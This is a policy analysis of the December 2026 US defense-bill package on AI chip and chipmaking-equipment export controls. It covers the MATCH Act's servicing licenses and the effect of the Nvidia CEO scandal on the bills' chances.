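By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act into the annual defense bill along with two bills on AI chips. They agreed during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but senators had put the package together in July, almost four months before the allegations appeared. Nvidia also doesn't make chipmaking equipment, which is the subject of the MATCH Act.

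### The allegations and the hearings

In early November, The New York Times reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, according to AsiaOne. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) identifies the other person as a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia. The Megaspeed connection raised export-control concerns because lawmakers already suspected foreign buyers of passing American chips to China.

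Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation on November 8, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). The next day, President Trump said that the FBI was looking into the allegations and that he supported Huang. Huang resigned on November 12. According to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026), the board reinstated him on November 23, after Trump assured the directors that Huang posed no risk to national security.

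Huang disputes that the former executive is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless. By November 11, no inquiry had established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone had obtained Nvidia's secrets, according to IANS. In late November the Justice and Commerce Departments were still investigating the separate question of whether Nvidia's customers had illegally sent its chips on to China.

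On December 1, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP questioned Huang privately for more than 11 hours. He told Congress that he had not compromised national security (Javaid and Bond, *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security*, 2026). Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had profited by putting national security at risk and "why our government let him do that".

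The committee also wanted to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's sales to China, the subject of AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026). It authorized a subpoena in case he didn't appear voluntarily on December 17. His testimony could also matter for the MATCH Act because BIS, which is part of his department, would decide many of the license applications under it.

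### Schumer's call on November 10

Chuck Schumer called for the three bills in a Senate floor speech on November 10. He also demanded a briefing for the intelligence committees on Chinese efforts to get information from American AI companies, and "a full accounting" of what he described as Trump's failure to deal with foreign espionage.

Warren had just issued a joint statement with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, calling for stronger export controls. They said they had urged the Commerce Department in March to reconsider Nvidia's licenses, and that Nvidia had since received approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips to China.

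John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the same day that Congress should put restrictions on chip exports in the defense bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that consensus for limits was growing in Congress, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Johnson's view mattered because the House had probably not included the MATCH Act in its own defense bill, so House leaders would have to agree to any Senate provision. Both men were talking about chips, not chipmaking equipment, though Moolenaar is also a cosponsor of the MATCH Act.

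Some conservatives wanted to keep such additions out of the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026) argued in a November 17 column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

### Chips, tracking and machines

A Chinese company that needs computing power to train an AI model could try to get it in four ways, and a different measure addresses each one.

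| What the company could do | Measure that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Buy American chips from the maker | AI Overwatch Act |
| Buy smuggled American chips | Chip Security Act |
| Rent American chips in a data center abroad | Commerce Department rule of November 16, and a part of the AI Overwatch Act |
| Buy Chinese chips made with foreign machines | MATCH Act |

Banks introduced the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act on April 30. It requires a license for any export of advanced AI chips to a country of concern and forbids blanket approvals, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The version in the defense package would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equally powerful chips for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses to allow those sales, so the ban would change little at first, but Trump could no longer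 offer Blackwell chips to China in trade talks.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Congress would have 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips. These presumably include the H200, one generation behind Blackwell, which the administration allows into China case by case. This power could prove weak. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but using it requires passing a resolution that the president can veto, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way.

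The Chip Security Act deals with chips that have already left the United States. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. One way to track a chip is to have a trusted server send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the message has gone at most 500 kilometers each way, so the chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

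Tracking would not stop a Chinese company from renting time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which its engineers could use from Beijing without any chip entering China. The Commerce Department's November 16 rule concerned this kind of remote access, and China's Foreign Ministry condemned the rule. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed language on the same problem in the AI Overwatch Act. The department can withdraw or loosen its rule, but if the act became law, only Congress could repeal it.

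Of the three bills, only the MATCH Act addresses what China can make for itself. It would matter more if the other two worked, because Chinese companies that couldn't get Nvidia's chips would want more of Huawei's, which SMIC makes on machines from ASML and other foreign suppliers.

The bills also had somewhat different supporters. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, was one of only two members who voted against the AI Overwatch Act in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but he later became an original cosponsor of the MATCH Act. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act had angered some of Trump's supporters, who thought it undermined his authority. The MATCH Act restricts the president too, but most of the sales it would stop are by foreign companies.

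### What the scandal changed for the MATCH Act

The scandal produced no new argument for restricting chipmaking equipment. Senators asked Huang about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and the relationship, which are all separate from the question of whether ASML should repair machines in Shanghai.

The scandal probably helped the MATCH Act by weakening Nvidia, the most powerful opponent of the other bills in the package. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that when Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act in 2025, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, led a parallel effort that won the backing of the White House's legislative office. In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). By November, it would have been much harder for the White House to grant that request quietly.

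Nvidia also seemed to soften its position. On November 30 it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips for US government audits. That comes close to what the Chip Security Act would require. At the December 3 hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million in 2025 lobbying against his bill, and complained to Huang that "now you're saying you're for it".

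The scandal may not be the only reason for the change, since Nvidia also had less Chinese business left to protect. It had stopped selling H200 chips to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter, according to Faisal.

It is unclear from the timing how much the scandal mattered. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters on November 9 that it made legislation on AI chips more likely to pass, as The Straits Times reported. But the three bills had been headed for the Senate defense bill since July, according to the article republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Congress often settles the defense bill's final text in early December anyway. Negotiators might have kept the package without the scandal, though they had dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier.

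There is better evidence that the scandal did not make the MATCH Act stricter. During negotiations, lawmakers reportedly weakened its most important restriction, on servicing. Schumer's call also led the Dutch government to campaign harder against the bill, which may have made a concession to ASML more attractive.

On December 5, Banks argued that the public was on his side too, saying that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. His claim differed slightly from the findings of the Ronald Reagan Institute survey he cited, in which 64 percent wanted US semiconductor trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI first, while 24 percent preferred to let American companies sell abroad. When asked directly about strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, 57 percent were in favor and 36 percent against. Those questions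 were about American chips and trade policy, so they don't show how voters would feel about restricting a Dutch company's repairs.

### Tim Scott's approval and the December terms

The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, so the defense bill's negotiators needed its chairman, Tim Scott, to agree. Scott had not sponsored the MATCH Act. On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, he approved adding all three bills to the defense bill. Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed.

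Banks gave a similar account on December 5, saying measures by McCormick, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts were "baked into" the bill, IANS reported. Ricketts is the MATCH Act's main Senate sponsor.

The known terms of the compromise come from press reports. According to Faisal, the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls and require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines in China. The table compares these terms with those in the earlier bills.

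| | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June | Reported compromise, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Servicing | License required, policy of denial | License required, no clear policy | US license required |
| Export licenses | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Unclear |
| Cryogenic etching machines | Named | Not named | Unclear |
| Expiry | None | Five years | Unclear |

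The negotiators appear to have adopted the Senate's deadline and an approach to servicing close to the House's. If Trump signed the bill on December 20, the deadline for the Netherlands and Japan would be May 19, 2027, unless the compromise allows an extension.

The terms that are still unclear could matter as much as the reported ones. It is unclear whether the list includes cryogenic etching machines, which matters to Tokyo Electron, or the equipment in entry 3B993, which matters to Chinese fabs making older chips. It is also unclear whether the final text covers SMIC's and Huawei's research partners, as the Senate bill did.

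### What a servicing license could mean

In October, IO+ described the MATCH Act as a bill that would bar ASML from servicing machines in China. Whether a license requirement would be much milder depends on how officials would judge the applications.

If the law told officials to refuse every application, the requirement would amount to a ban. The Senate bill did this, so the reported change must mean that officials could approve at least some work. A presumption of denial would allow a few exceptions, such as repairs to prevent a dangerous gas leak. If officials judged each case on its merits, they could approve most of ASML's current work.

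Past practice is mixed. The American toolmakers stopped supporting advanced Chinese fabs after October 2022, even though they could have applied for licenses. But when one equipment maker applied to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024, BIS approved more than four-fifths of the applications it decided. BIS judged most equipment for SMIC case by case, so those approvals are a poor guide to how it would treat repairs at SMIC's most advanced fabs.

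Licensing delays could also act as a restriction. About a sixth of that company's applications were still pending when the House Select Committee on the CCP examined them. A DUV immersion machine needs a specialist visit about every six months, so a fab that waited eight months for a license would miss at least one visit. China has more than 300 of these machines, which together need at least 600 visits a year. BIS is already short of staff and could hardly review each visit separately, but it could issue licenses that covered a whole fab for several years.

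Licenses can also carry conditions. For example, BIS could let ASML replace a worn-out laser at a fab making 28 nm chips but forbid ASML's engineers from installing upgrades or helping the fab raise its yield. The fab could then maintain production without getting much help in moving to more advanced chips. But officials would have to know what the fab was really making, which is already in dispute at some of SMIC's sites.

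A license system has one advantage over a ban for the United States, because ASML would have to tell BIS which machine needed work, where it was and who owned it to get a license. US officials find it very hard to learn this for themselves in China. If ASML's engineers had to leave, BIS would lose that information and Chinese fabs would turn to unofficial repairers.

The main drawback for the bill's supporters is that the president would keep control of the restriction that could slow Chinese chipmaking most in the first few years. If China restricted rare earth exports in 2027, for example, the administration could offer to approve more servicing licenses in exchange for China relenting, without a vote in Congress. Many Democrats supported the MATCH Act partly to prevent such deals. The administration may also already have the power to restrict servicing. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington’s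 Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that continued servicing speeds up China's progress toward its own immersion machines, and that existing US rules offer a way to respond. If Chiu is right, the new law would mainly require the administration to use a power it already has.

ASML would probably lose less revenue than the 14 to 15 percent loss its finance chief expected from a full ban. With lenient licensing the loss could be small, although Chinese fabs might buy fewer machines if they couldn't be sure of getting them repaired.

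The change does much less to address the Dutch government's objection to American jurisdiction over Dutch exports. ASML would now have to ask Washington before sending a Dutch engineer to repair a Dutch machine. Under the earlier texts, an ally that adopted matching controls in time could decide on license applications itself. Faisal mentions only US permission, which may be a simplification. But if the compromise requires an American license in every case, the Netherlands would have less reason to tighten its own rules.

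### The remaining steps

As of December 6, Congress had not passed the defense bill. According to Faisal, Bloomberg had reported that negotiators might release the text that week. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to the House bill but lists no compromise with the Senate.

The full Senate seems not to have passed its own defense bill by December 5, when Banks spoke of what senators were "about to do". A defense bill could still become law without that vote. In 2021 and 2022, leaders of the armed services committees negotiated a text without waiting for the Senate to pass its version, and both chambers then voted on the result. In 2026, the House and Senate would have to pass the same text, which in practice would require 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president would have to sign it. If the MATCH Act hadn't passed by the end of the current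 Congress on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

The greatest danger to the MATCH Act at this stage may be the SAVE America Act, which concerns voter eligibility. The defense bill that the House passed on July 22 also contains that act, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Most Democrats oppose the act, and Senate Democrats have enough votes to block the defense bill, as they did in July for other reasons. Removing the SAVE America Act could lose Republican votes in the House, where the plan for debating the defense bill passed by only three votes.

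The White House had not taken a public position on the three bills by mid-July, and it didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about them on November 10. Trump strongly supported Huang and called him twice during Huang's 11 days out of office. But he could support Huang without opposing the bills, especially if Nvidia had stopped fighting them. Republican leaders in Congress would also have been less likely to agree to the package if they had expected Trump to reject it.

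Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace in *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. West is probably right, but Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law protecting social media companies, and Congress overrode the veto.

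In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected Trump and Congress to make a deal in which Huang stayed at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chip exports. He gave no separate figure for the MATCH Act, and Congress could pass two of the measures without it. Marketplace published his forecast on December 3, before the Senate hearing began. If all the necessary lawmakers had in fact approved the package by that evening, the MATCH Act's chances were probably better than 65 percent.
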